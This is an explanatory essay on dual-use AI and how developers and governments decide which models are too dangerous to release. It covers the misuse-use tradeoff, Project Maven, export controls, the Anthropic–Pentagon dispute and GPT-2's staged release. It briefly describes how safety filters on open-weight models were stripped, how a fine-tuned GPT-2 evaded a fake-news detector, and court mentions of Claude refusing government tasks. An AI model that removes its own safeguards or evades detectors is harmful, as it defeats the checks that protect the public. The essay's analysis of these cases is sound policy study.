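# Dual-use AI and the difficulty of deciding which systems are too dangerous to release

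## What "dual-use" and "release" mean

Dual-use AI is artificial intelligence that does useful work but could also help someone cause serious harm. A model that designs medicines can also design poisons, and one that repairs software can find vulnerabilities for an attacker to exploit. Developers have to decide who may have access to such a system and on what conditions, and some systems may be too dangerous to release at all. The decision is hardest with frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time, because each can do so many tasks that nobody can list all the dangerous ones in advance. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found no overarching standard for responsible release and no body with the standing to set one. Developers, governments and researchers have since proposed several standards, but they disagree about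 where to set the threshold for danger and what evidence would show that a model has crossed it.

### The two senses of "dual-use"

In the older sense, used in arms control and export law, a dual-use item is one with both civilian and military uses. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, a summary of the European Union's 2021 regulation, includes software and technology in this category as well as goods. The regulation places duties on exporters because the concern is who ends up with the item.

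The life sciences use the word differently. The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) gives the arms-control meaning and then describes a different "dual use dilemma", in which the same techniques serve human betterment and bioterrorism. This second sense separates benefit from harm, whoever is acting. Military use can be harmless, as when an army plans its food deliveries with a model, and a criminal can use the same model to empty bank accounts. Export law keeps the arms-control meaning, but debates over releasing AI nearly always use the second. US officials later wrote a version of that second sense into a legal definition of the "dual-use foundation model".

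Software flaws show why the benefits and harms of dual-use AI are hard to separate. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. To find one, a model has to read the code, work out an input that the programmers did not foresee, and check that the input breaks something. A maintainer needs this work done to write a repair, and an attacker needs the same work done to break in. Their actions differ only after the model has finished, when one reports the flaw and the other uses it.

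Anthropic attributes the model's strength in cybersecurity to its general ability to understand and modify complex software. If that is right, removing its ability to find flaws would probably make it a worse programmer too. Useful and harmful abilities can be just as closely linked in a narrower system. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) recounts how two researchers altered MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally penalises toxic molecules. In 2021 they reversed that one setting and ran the program for a few hours on a 2015 laptop. It produced over 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX.

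### Release as a scale

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) calls the common division of models into open and closed a false dichotomy. It borrows Solaiman's six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. For questions of danger, the scale can be reduced to four steps, which differ in who can use the model, who can alter it, and whether the developer can reverse the release.

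| Step | Who can use the model | Who can alter it | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, or some of them | The developer | Yes, unless someone steals or leaks the model |
| Trusted access | Users whom the developer has vetted | The developer | Yes, user by user |
| Public access | Anyone who signs up, free or paid | The developer; users only through tools it offers them | Yes, by changing the safeguards or withdrawing the model |
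| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware to run it | Anyone who downloads it | No |

Internal use can be so closed that outsiders do not know the system exists. Only the developer can study the system, so a few rich companies both hold the power and judge the risk. This is one reason Solaiman does not treat the closed end of the scale as the safe end. Trusted access opens a system to some vetted outsiders. Anthropic, for example, offered Mythos Preview as a gated preview to participants in Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Vetting does not fully control who gets access, since a vetted user can share a password or a screen.

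With public access, the developer still runs the model on its own servers, so it can limit misuse through safeguards such as filtering answers, watching for suspicious patterns, capping the number of requests and closing accounts. Toby Shevlane named this arrangement "structured access", and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes it as control through an interface that lets the developer enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. That paper also points out that developers have so far chosen the step themselves, and proposes that regulators administer the tiers instead. A developer can later withdraw the model, but people will still know about any flaws they found with it.

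Releasing a model with open weights is irreversible. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run the model, train it further and remove its safeguards without the developer's oversight. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code. Vetting downloaders doesn't restrict access for long, because one of them can pass the file on. Stable Diffusion's developer meant to begin with hosted access only, but according to Solaiman, the weights leaked 12 days later. Hardware limits who can run a large model, though companies and public bodies have worked to lower that barrier. Some developers also publish the training data and code, which helps outsiders study or rebuild the system.

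Staged release is better thought of as movement along the scale than as a level on it, which is how Solaiman classifies it. A developer starts near the closed end and opens up over weeks or months, studying misuse along the way. The developer can stop and turn back at any point until the system is fully open.

### The precedent in the life sciences

Biologists had to draw this kind of line well before AI developers did. The National Academies asked a committee chaired by Gerald Fink how to prevent the destructive use of biotechnology without stopping legitimate research. The committee's 2004 book, better known as the Fink Report, named seven "experiments of concern", including work that would defeat a vaccine, make a pathogen more virulent or transmissible, or help it escape detection. Under the committee's proposal, researchers would declare such work on a form before starting, a local biosafety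 committee would review it, and hard cases would go to a national committee.

The U.S. Government's *Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* (2012) turned this into a rule with two lists. The first covered 15 agents and toxins, including Ebola virus and the anthrax bacterium, and the second covered seven effects similar to those in the Fink Report. A federally funded project came up for review if it involved something on the first list and could reasonably be expected to produce something on the second. Officials then asked whether someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. The list-based test needs little judgement, since a laboratory manager can mostly apply it by checking the lists. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, call the framework the most technically mature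 attempt to use thresholds to govern capabilities that could enable mass harm.

A list covers only what its makers thought of. The Fink committee warned that its seven classes dealt only with microbes and would have to grow. In July 2026 the US government dropped its list of agents. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the seven outcomes in nearly the same words, applies them to any biological agent, and adds the condition that the research could have "significant negative societal consequences". Its drafters describe the change as a move from a list-based to a risk-based approach. Because somebody now has to judge the risk, the policy also requires a single independent body to review doubtful projects. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the National Institutes of Health notice announcing the change, keeps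 research already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency has set its own requirements.

Even a complete list of agents and experiments would fit a general-purpose model badly. The entries on the biologists' lists are things a researcher sets out to do or handle. But if Mythos Preview's skill at finding zero-days came with its skill at programming, nobody at Anthropic needed to propose an experiment for the model to learn to find them. A biologist can also say before the work begins that it involves anthrax, whereas a developer learns much of what a model can do by testing it after training, and Anderljung and Hazell expect those tests to miss some misuses. Jackson and colleagues similarly point out that risk calculations in the nuclear and aerospace industries rely on engineers being able to specify and bound the ways a system fails, which is not possible for a model with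 general abilities in an open-ended setting.

The new US policy mostly does not address AI. It covers a plan to make a dangerous organism, even if a computer model produced the design, but it does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's lists of concern. The government kept the half of the old scheme that listed harmful outcomes. That half is easier to apply to AI than the half it dropped, because one can ask whether any given model would help someone cause one of those outcomes.

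### The trade-off between misuse and use

Nearly every measure that stops bad uses of a model also gets in the way of good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and give a formula for it, the product of two ratios:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average benefit of a use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses wrongly caught) × (average effect on the misuses caught ÷ average effect on the uses caught)

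The first ratio describes the model and its users, and the second describes the restriction. One verbal definition in the paper inverts the second ratio, but the formula matches the argument. When the product of the two ratios is above 1, the harm the restriction prevents exceeds the benefit it destroys, leaving aside what the restriction costs to run.

Suppose, for example, that one request in 10,000 is malicious and that a misuse does 1,000 times as much harm as a legitimate use does good. The Value Ratio is then 0.1. Withholding the model stops every misuse and every legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the product is 0.1, which means the lost benefit is ten times the prevented harm. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses has a Targetedness Ratio of 30 and a product of 3, so it is worth using.

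If the average misuse is a hundred times worse, the Value Ratio rises to 10, and both measures pass easily, the filter with 300 and withholding with 10. But the filter still lets through a tenth of the harm, which is now as large as the whole benefit of the model, so withholding produces a very slightly better total despite its far lower score. A developer can therefore use the formula to judge whether a restriction is better than none, but may choose the wrong restriction by comparing scores. People who agree about a model's ordinary benefits may still disagree about its release because the decision depends on the size of a rare harm, which is the number they know least about.

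Anderljung and Hazell concede that restricting a capability is imprecise, because it happens long before any harm, when the developer knows little about what the user will do. They would usually rather limit the damage or punish the culprit afterwards. They think restrictions are warranted when those later remedies are too weak, the harm is large, and a targeted restriction exists. They also note that restrictions can have good and bad side effects. Spam filtering makes email much more useful, but academics who lose access to a model can no longer examine it for faults.

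### Why the danger is not a property of the model alone

Inspecting a model cannot by itself supply the numbers the formula needs, partly because the harm depends on the user. A burglar and a network's own security staff may ask the same question about the best ways to hack that network. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) argues that a system which judges only the content of a request will therefore refuse some honest people and serve some dishonest ones. An attacker can also break a forbidden question into harmless-looking technical ones, such as which features of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. Wybitul proposes that users prove who they are before they get answers in high-risk fields. Nobody has yet tested this design, and an affiliation with a laboratory is only indirect evidence of what a person intends.

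The harm also depends on the safeguards. A developer can filter requests and outputs when a model runs on its own servers, but people who download the weights can run them without that filter. Whether a model is too dangerous to release therefore depends on who would get access and what protections would be in place.

The danger of releasing a model also depends on what other people already have. The researchers who made MegaSyn search for toxic molecules had built it from public data and software, so withholding their copy would not have stopped a competent chemist from building another. People debating open release call the risk that a release adds its marginal risk. Anderljung and Hazell reply that it is still worth reducing the number of people who can do the harm, even if a determined few can train their own model. They add that a toxin designed on a computer hurts nobody until someone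 obtains the chemicals and makes it. The supply of rival models and the control of such chemicals can both change within months, so the right decision about a model can change even if the model does not.

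## The debate over military and commercial AI around 2018

The two senses of "dual-use" produced two separate arguments in 2018. AI researchers argued about publication, because people who might misuse a new method could read about it as easily as colleagues could. Employees of technology companies argued about work for military customers. That autumn, the US government also asked which kinds of AI should need an export licence. The systems in dispute were mostly image classifiers and programs that translated text or played games, far weaker than the models developers restrict today. Nobody that year set a level of ability at which a system would be too dangerous to release, though these arguments included early versions of several later proposals.

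### The case for publishing less

In February 2018 Brundage, Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the fullest early treatment of the problem. Most of its 26 authors worked at universities, think tanks or OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory. Two of them, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, later helped found Anthropic. The report looks no more than five years ahead and covers only the deliberate use of AI to undermine someone else's security. It excludes accidents and the danger that rival developers would neglect safety to stay ahead.

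*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2018, argued that AI could lower the cost of attacks by doing some of the work that needs skilled people. The number of skilled people willing to do this work limits such attacks, so with AI, more people could carry out a given attack, more often and against more targets. The report also expected some attacks that humans could not manage unaided, and others that would be better aimed and harder to trace.

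"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a 2018 report, sorted threats into three domains. In digital security, fraudsters have had to choose between sending a few convincing emails and many crude ones, and AI would let them send many convincing ones. The physical security scenarios included attackers crashing driverless cars or directing thousands of tiny drones at once. Political security covered mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video, which the report described as most worrying under authoritarian governments but also a threat to public debate in democracies.

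"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they work on, and should contact the relevant people when they can foresee a harmful application. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as the "red teams" that computer-security staff use to attack their own systems. More people should take part in the discussion, including ethicists and the general public. These recommendations concern how people in the field should behave, and a laboratory could follow all of them and still have no way to decide whether to release a particular system.

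The passage on openness in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), written mainly as questions, came closest to addressing which systems are too dangerous to release. Should some research, for example on digital security, go through a risk assessment before publication to decide how open it should be? Could companies sell access to a system on their own servers without revealing the technical details? Could researchers share some results only with organisations that meet standards of security and ethics? The paper's example of selective sharing was AI research on offensive hacking, which trusted organisations might use to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, eight years later, closely resembles this example.

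Brundage and colleagues took their precedent from computer security, where researchers often keep a flaw secret until the maintainer has had time to fix it. The comparison supports delay more than permanent secrecy. Repairing a software flaw makes it much less useful to attackers, so the delay has a natural end, but no single repair makes a method for faking voices harmless. They saw a related difficulty with selling access from a central server, and asked how long this would last as computing power and expertise spread.

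The paper did not recommend any of these measures, and raised the question of whether risk assessment before publication was premature. It also stressed that openness helps researchers build on each other's work, and warned companies not to use fears of misuse as a cover for commercial secrecy. It offered little evidence that restriction works. It said that Reddit and other websites had probably slowed less sophisticated users by cracking down on "deepfakes", videos with one person's face swapped onto another's body. The crackdown was only a few months old, and the paper's assessment was not based on any measurement of its effects.

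In its Charter of April 2018, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future, while sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Clark (2018), then at OpenAI, attached the Charter to his testimony before a House of Representatives subcommittee that month. OpenAI did not specify in this passage which concerns would count, how serious they would have to be or who would decide, so an outsider could not have used it to tell a justified refusal to publish from an unjustified one.

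Worry about competitors could also lead a laboratory to publish less. Willison, a software developer who has compared successive versions of OpenAI's mission statement, found that in 2018 it dropped a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities". Worry about misuse or about competitors could equally explain the deletion. OpenAI quoted the Charter passage in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2. Its 2026 principles are no more exact. According to ChatAI's comparison of the two documents, *OpenAI Rewrites Its Founding Principles for the First Time in Eight Years*, the company now allows that it may have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience", which ChatAI interprets as reserving a right to restrict access.

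### Project Maven and Google's principles

The military argument began with Google's contract for Project Maven, which the Pentagon had set up in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video that was arriving faster than analysts could watch it. The news site Gizmodo reported Google's involvement in March 2018. Google replied that it was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning software, and that the system flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only. Anyone could download TensorFlow for free, so the Pentagon could have used it without Google's agreement, but the contract also provided the help of Google's engineers.

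More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and promise that the company would never build "warfare technology". They argued that Google couldn't hand moral responsibility for its technology to a customer, and that the work would damage users' trust worldwide. Google's assurances did not satisfy them, since a system that picks out people and vehicles in drone footage can help somebody choose a target even if a human makes the final decision. In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, published a letter supporting the employees. Its signatories feared that once commanders trusted automatic recognition, they might soon let drones kill without human approval.

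Supporters of military work argued that refusing it could also harm people. Robert Work, who had created Maven as deputy secretary of defense, accepted that its results might lead to a strike, but said they might also save the lives of American and allied troops. He also thought it inconsistent for Google to turn down the Pentagon while running an AI centre in China, where he expected the armed forces to benefit from any research. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made the case from a company's perspective in *Technology and the US military* in October 2018. He wrote that the people who defend the country should have its best technology, and that a company that withdraws loses its chance to influence how they use it. The Pentagon argued in its first AI strategy, published in February 2019, that better awareness of what is on the ground could reduce harm to civilians.

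Both sides made claims about consequences that could in principle be checked. Comparing the error rate of Maven's software with that of tired analysts watching the same video would have helped to show whether the software endangered civilians or protected them. But for many of the employees, the main question was whether a company with users in nearly every country should help one country's armed forces, which that comparison could not have answered.

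On June 1 Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew its Maven contract when it ended in 2019. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors. A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed four kinds of application the company would not pursue: technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons, surveillance that violates international norms, and anything whose purpose violates international law and human rights. He added that Google would still work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

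The weapons clause in Google's 2018 AI principles covered weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. A missile's guidance system would clearly qualify. Project Maven would have been harder to classify, because sorting video injures nobody and the Pentagon uses the results for many things. A general-purpose model would rarely qualify, since injury is not its principal purpose, even if it would greatly help someone plan an attack.

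Another part of the principles fits dual-use systems better. Google said that where it saw a material risk of harm, it would proceed only if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. In judging likely uses, it would consider how easily someone could adapt a technology for harmful use, whether the technology was unique or already widely available, and whether its impact would be significant. These factors are close to the quantities in Anderljung and Hazell's formula, and the one about availability is an early statement of the idea of marginal risk. Google gave no figures for any of them and judged its own compliance. It did apply the principles that October, when it withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would comply with them.

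In April 2018 more than 50 AI researchers, organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a military AI centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. They ended the boycott within days, after KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control, with "meaningful" left to the university to interpret.

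### Export control and "emerging technologies"

One might expect export law to be more precise than the pledges, because exporters have to know whether a product needs a licence. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. Section 1758 required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and gave the Commerce Department power to control their export. Once officials identified a technology, exporters would need a licence to send it to, at a minimum, countries under a US embargo.

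The Act did not say which technologies these were. In November the department asked the public, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018). The Bureau, the part of the department that runs export controls, listed 14 broad categories to consider, from biotechnology to hypersonic flight. Under artificial intelligence it named 11 examples:

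- neural networks and deep learning
- evolutionary and genetic computation
- reinforcement learning
- computer vision
- expert systems
- speech and audio processing
- natural language processing
- planning, including game playing
- audio and video manipulation, including deepfakes
- AI cloud technologies
- AI chips

The Commerce list set out topics for comment and did not yet impose controls on any of them. Nearly all the entries are methods or fields of research, and knowing which of these a product uses tells you almost nothing about the harm it could do. A spam filter and a system for choosing bombing targets might both use a neural network. Unlike the biologists' lists described in the previous section, which paired an agent with a dangerous effect, the Commerce list did not name any dangerous effects.

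The Bureau of Industry and Security knew that it lacked a criterion for deciding which technologies to control. It asked the public how to define emerging technology, how to identify the specific technologies that matter to national security, and how controls would affect American technological leadership. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 required officials to consider how far foreign countries had developed a technology and whether controls would limit its spread to those countries. A technology could therefore be dangerous and still be a poor candidate for control because rivals already had it. People who defend open AI models make a similar argument about marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what existing technology already poses.

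The law firm Orrick told clients in *Initiative to Designate Emerging and Foundational Technologies* (2018) that the government was unlikely to designate all AI, but would probably take a broad view because sensitive technology is hard to identify as it emerges from industry. *Commerce Extends Deadline for Public Comments to Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (Trade Practitioner, 2018) reported that the Commerce Department had extended the deadline for public comments from December 19 to January 10.

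University associations and technology trade groups objected to the breadth of the categories. They pointed out that much of the software was already public and that developers abroad could build the rest, so if only the United States imposed controls, its firms would lose customers without keeping the technology from anyone. Universities also worried that a laboratory might need licences for its own foreign students, because American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. The Bureau had said that it did not want to extend its authority over "fundamental research", but companies were still unsure about products built on that research. The consultation also did little for those worried about publication, because a university could publish a method that a company might need a licence to sell.

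The first control on AI software to follow was very narrow. In January 2020 the Bureau began requiring a licence to export certain software for training neural networks to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The requirement applied to every country except Canada. Google had worked on a similar task for Maven. Most of the other headings never became controls on AI software, though the Bureau restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. That year it also stopped trying to sort technologies into "emerging" and "foundational". The government turned to export control again in a June 2026 order.

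### Three tests without a threshold

The Pentagon's critics and supporters disagreed about who may use AI and for what purpose, while the publication debate was about what researchers may share and with whom. Rules on either question can be strict without measuring how dangerous a system is. Anthropic's flaw-finding model, Claude Mythos Preview, illustrates this when judged by the proposals of 2018. It would pass Google's weapons clause, because its principal purpose is not to injure anyone. It would fall under at least two of the Commerce Department's headings, which also cover every translation program. Brundage and colleagues would presumably have wanted a risk assessment, since they were especially concerned about digital security, but they hadn't said what the assessors should measure or what result should stop a release.

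The lack of a threshold for dangerous ability was partly excusable. Setting one requires a way to measure that ability, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) listed forecasting how AI would improve cyberattacks among the research still to be done. The lack of measurements did little harm while systems were weak. A company could also decide whether to take a military contract without testing the system, because it knew the customer and could ask what the system was for. Those answers were no longer enough once customers wanted one general-purpose model for everything.

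### The end of Google's pledge

In February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it would not pursue, including the clause on weapons. In a blog post explaining the new principles, senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and testing, and says it will align its work with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

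This is largely the argument that Work and Smith made against the pledge in 2018. Google had changed its view of the consequences of refusing, mainly because it gave more weight to competition between countries. No test had shown that military AI was safer than the employees feared. A commitment based on such a judgement lasts only as long as the company's leaders hold that judgement, and the employees who had asked for the pledge had no power to enforce it.

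### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A year later the Pentagon was in dispute with Anthropic, which had kept some limits on military use of its AI. Anthropic had been supplying Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The fullest account of what followed is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Military users had a special version, Claude Gov, and a more permissive usage policy than the public. The policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

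In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given what a mistake could do. On surveillance, the company was mostly concerned that AI is so capable that it allows kinds of monitoring lawmakers had never considered when they wrote the existing rules. Testing Claude against an agreed error rate could in principle settle the objection about weapons, but not the one about surveillance, which depends on what the law ought to allow.

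Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war (formerly secretary of defense), met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and in early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

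The Pentagon's defenders think the issue is control. Writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of critical technology reserving a say over lawful military operations, because commanders then cannot be certain what the technology will do for them. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, likewise said in a post quoted by the trade publication MeriTalk that authority over the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". This is a serious argument about democratic accountability, since nobody elected Anthropic and the next company's limits might be worse.

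The facts about Claude Gov weaken the security argument. The two limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see what the Pentagon did with the model. The Pentagon had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force. The government at first claimed that Anthropic could access the model after delivery, but later backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust a company that was so hostile in public.

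Judge Rita Lin found that insufficient. On August 27 she ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused supply-chain law. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company as essential to national security only days before he labelled it a danger. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026), treats this point as central.

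That decision covered only one of the two designations. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the majority's view that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority", because weighing the risks of new technology was his responsibility.

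The courts applied different statutes, so both decisions can stand. They differ most on how closely judges should examine an official's claim that something is dangerous. The majority's point about training and updates would apply to any developer that trains and can update a model, so it does not show why Anthropic was riskier than its rivals. The majority's reliance on the secretary's judgement is easier to defend, but it lets the government treat a company as a security risk without showing that its model is more dangerous than anyone else's.

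Anthropic's competitors make the distinction even harder to see. OpenAI said in principles published in July 2026 that its Pentagon contracts exclude mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On paper, these limits go at least as far as the two Anthropic kept. They are hard to reconcile with Hegseth's January 2026 instruction that every AI contract must allow any lawful use, unless they mostly repeat what the law or military policy already forbids. OpenAI says its role is to help inform decisions about military AI, not to make them alone, which is a more deferential position than Anthropic's. Some of its employees were less deferential and joined Google employees in March in filing a brief supporting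 Anthropic, in their personal capacities. Employees had also taken a public position on military AI in 2018.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast.

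The Pentagon has meanwhile been replacing Claude. It cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, xAI and Google as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Google, which had given up Maven eight years before, was now a candidate for far more sensitive work. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department expected to finish moving its classified work within weeks. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on November 20 that it was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays his remarks from CNBC. He also complained that Anthropic's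 terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, a much broader restriction than the two limits in the court's account.

Michael had treated Anthropic's cybersecurity model, Mythos, differently. In May he called it "a separate national security moment" because it was so good at finding and repairing software flaws, and said the whole government was dealing with it. On December 1, with the designation still in force, Anthropic made Claude Mythos 5.2 available to vetted cybersecurity teams in the US public sector through Amazon's government cloud. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that approved customers there can use it even for work covered by US arms-export rules.

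## The case for withholding a model and releasing it in stages

A developer unsure whether a model is dangerous can wait for better evidence, and meanwhile release a weaker version or let a few people use the full one. The developer only has to judge that the model might be dangerous and that time will help, so there is no need for an agreed threshold for danger. OpenAI took this approach in 2019 with the text generator GPT-2, a year after Brundage and colleagues asked whether some AI research should go through a risk assessment before publication. In 2026 Anthropic withheld a far more capable system, Claude Mythos Preview.

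### Why waiting can be worth its cost

A developer knows least about misuse on the day it finishes a model, because no outsider has yet tried to misuse it. Waiting lets the developer gather evidence before it publishes the weights, which it cannot take back. Others can also use the time, for instance to repair software or build detectors.

Suppose a model would produce benefits worth 10 if it is harmless and damage worth 100 if it is dangerous, and the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of 4.5 (0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100), which is better than never releasing it. Suppose also that a nine-month delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth. If the developer finds out in that time whether the model is dangerous, and releases it only if it is harmless, the expected value rises to 8.55. If the developer learns nothing but others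 prepare well enough to halve the damage, the expected value is 6.05. If the developer learns nothing and nobody prepares, it is 3.55, which is worse than releasing the model immediately.

The case for delay depends on how people use the time and on what competitors do. If a competitor releases an equally capable model, waiting still delays the model's benefits but prevents little harm. There is no standard length for a staged release. Solaiman thought that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

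### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model could continue an opening passage in coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. The company had trained four versions, and those with more parameters (learned numbers) generally wrote better. It released the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February, the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the 1.5-billion version in November. Because anyone could download the weights of a released version, OpenAI could protect against misuse only by delaying each release. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), it hoped the delays would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

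*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), is the fullest record of how OpenAI used the time between releases. Many of them worked at OpenAI, so the company was largely assessing its own decision, but it also shared the larger models with four outside research groups. These groups could use the models only for approved research and had to report every four weeks. They also had to send OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them to a publisher, though OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

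Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers would believe the model's fake news. They had each of the three larger versions continue a New York Times article 20 times, then chose the three or four most readable results. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. They found the two largest versions' stories credible around 75% of the time, a rate statistically similar to that for real Times articles.

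Choosing the best stories by hand makes the model look better than it is, so Kreps and McCain ran a second study with an automated process. The gap between the two largest versions was smaller than the gap between the 355-million and 774-million versions, and the largest did better mainly in its best stories, not on average. Readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. By this measure, most of GPT-2's ability to deceive was publicly available by August, and withholding the largest version for three more months did little to protect people.

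OpenAI also tested whether software could detect GPT-2's writing. People had written half the samples, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs was 88% accurate for the smallest version of GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. Its accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when OpenAI limited GPT-2 to the 40 most likely next words. A stronger detector, built on another language model, RoBERTa, was about 95% accurate on the largest version's text.

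That figure would be less reassuring on the internet, where people wrote most of the text in 2019. If one text in 100 came from GPT-2 and the detector misclassified about 5% of each kind, people would have written roughly five in six of the texts it flagged. People can also make GPT-2's text harder to recognise. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained copies of the model on four kinds of extremist writing, and the copies quickly began using each ideology's vocabulary. In a small test, an existing fake-news detector missed most of their output. OpenAI published its own detector to help defenders but acknowledged that others could use it to learn to evade detection.

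OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. Some users discussed misusing GPT-2, but OpenAI found no clear evidence that they were sharing malicious code, and they seemed to lack the skill for a serious attack. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the users' interest, which had declined by mid-May, to press coverage of the announcement. OpenAI's warning had therefore probably drawn some would-be abusers to the model. The researchers said they could not rule out misuse by states and skilled criminals, who seldom plan in public.

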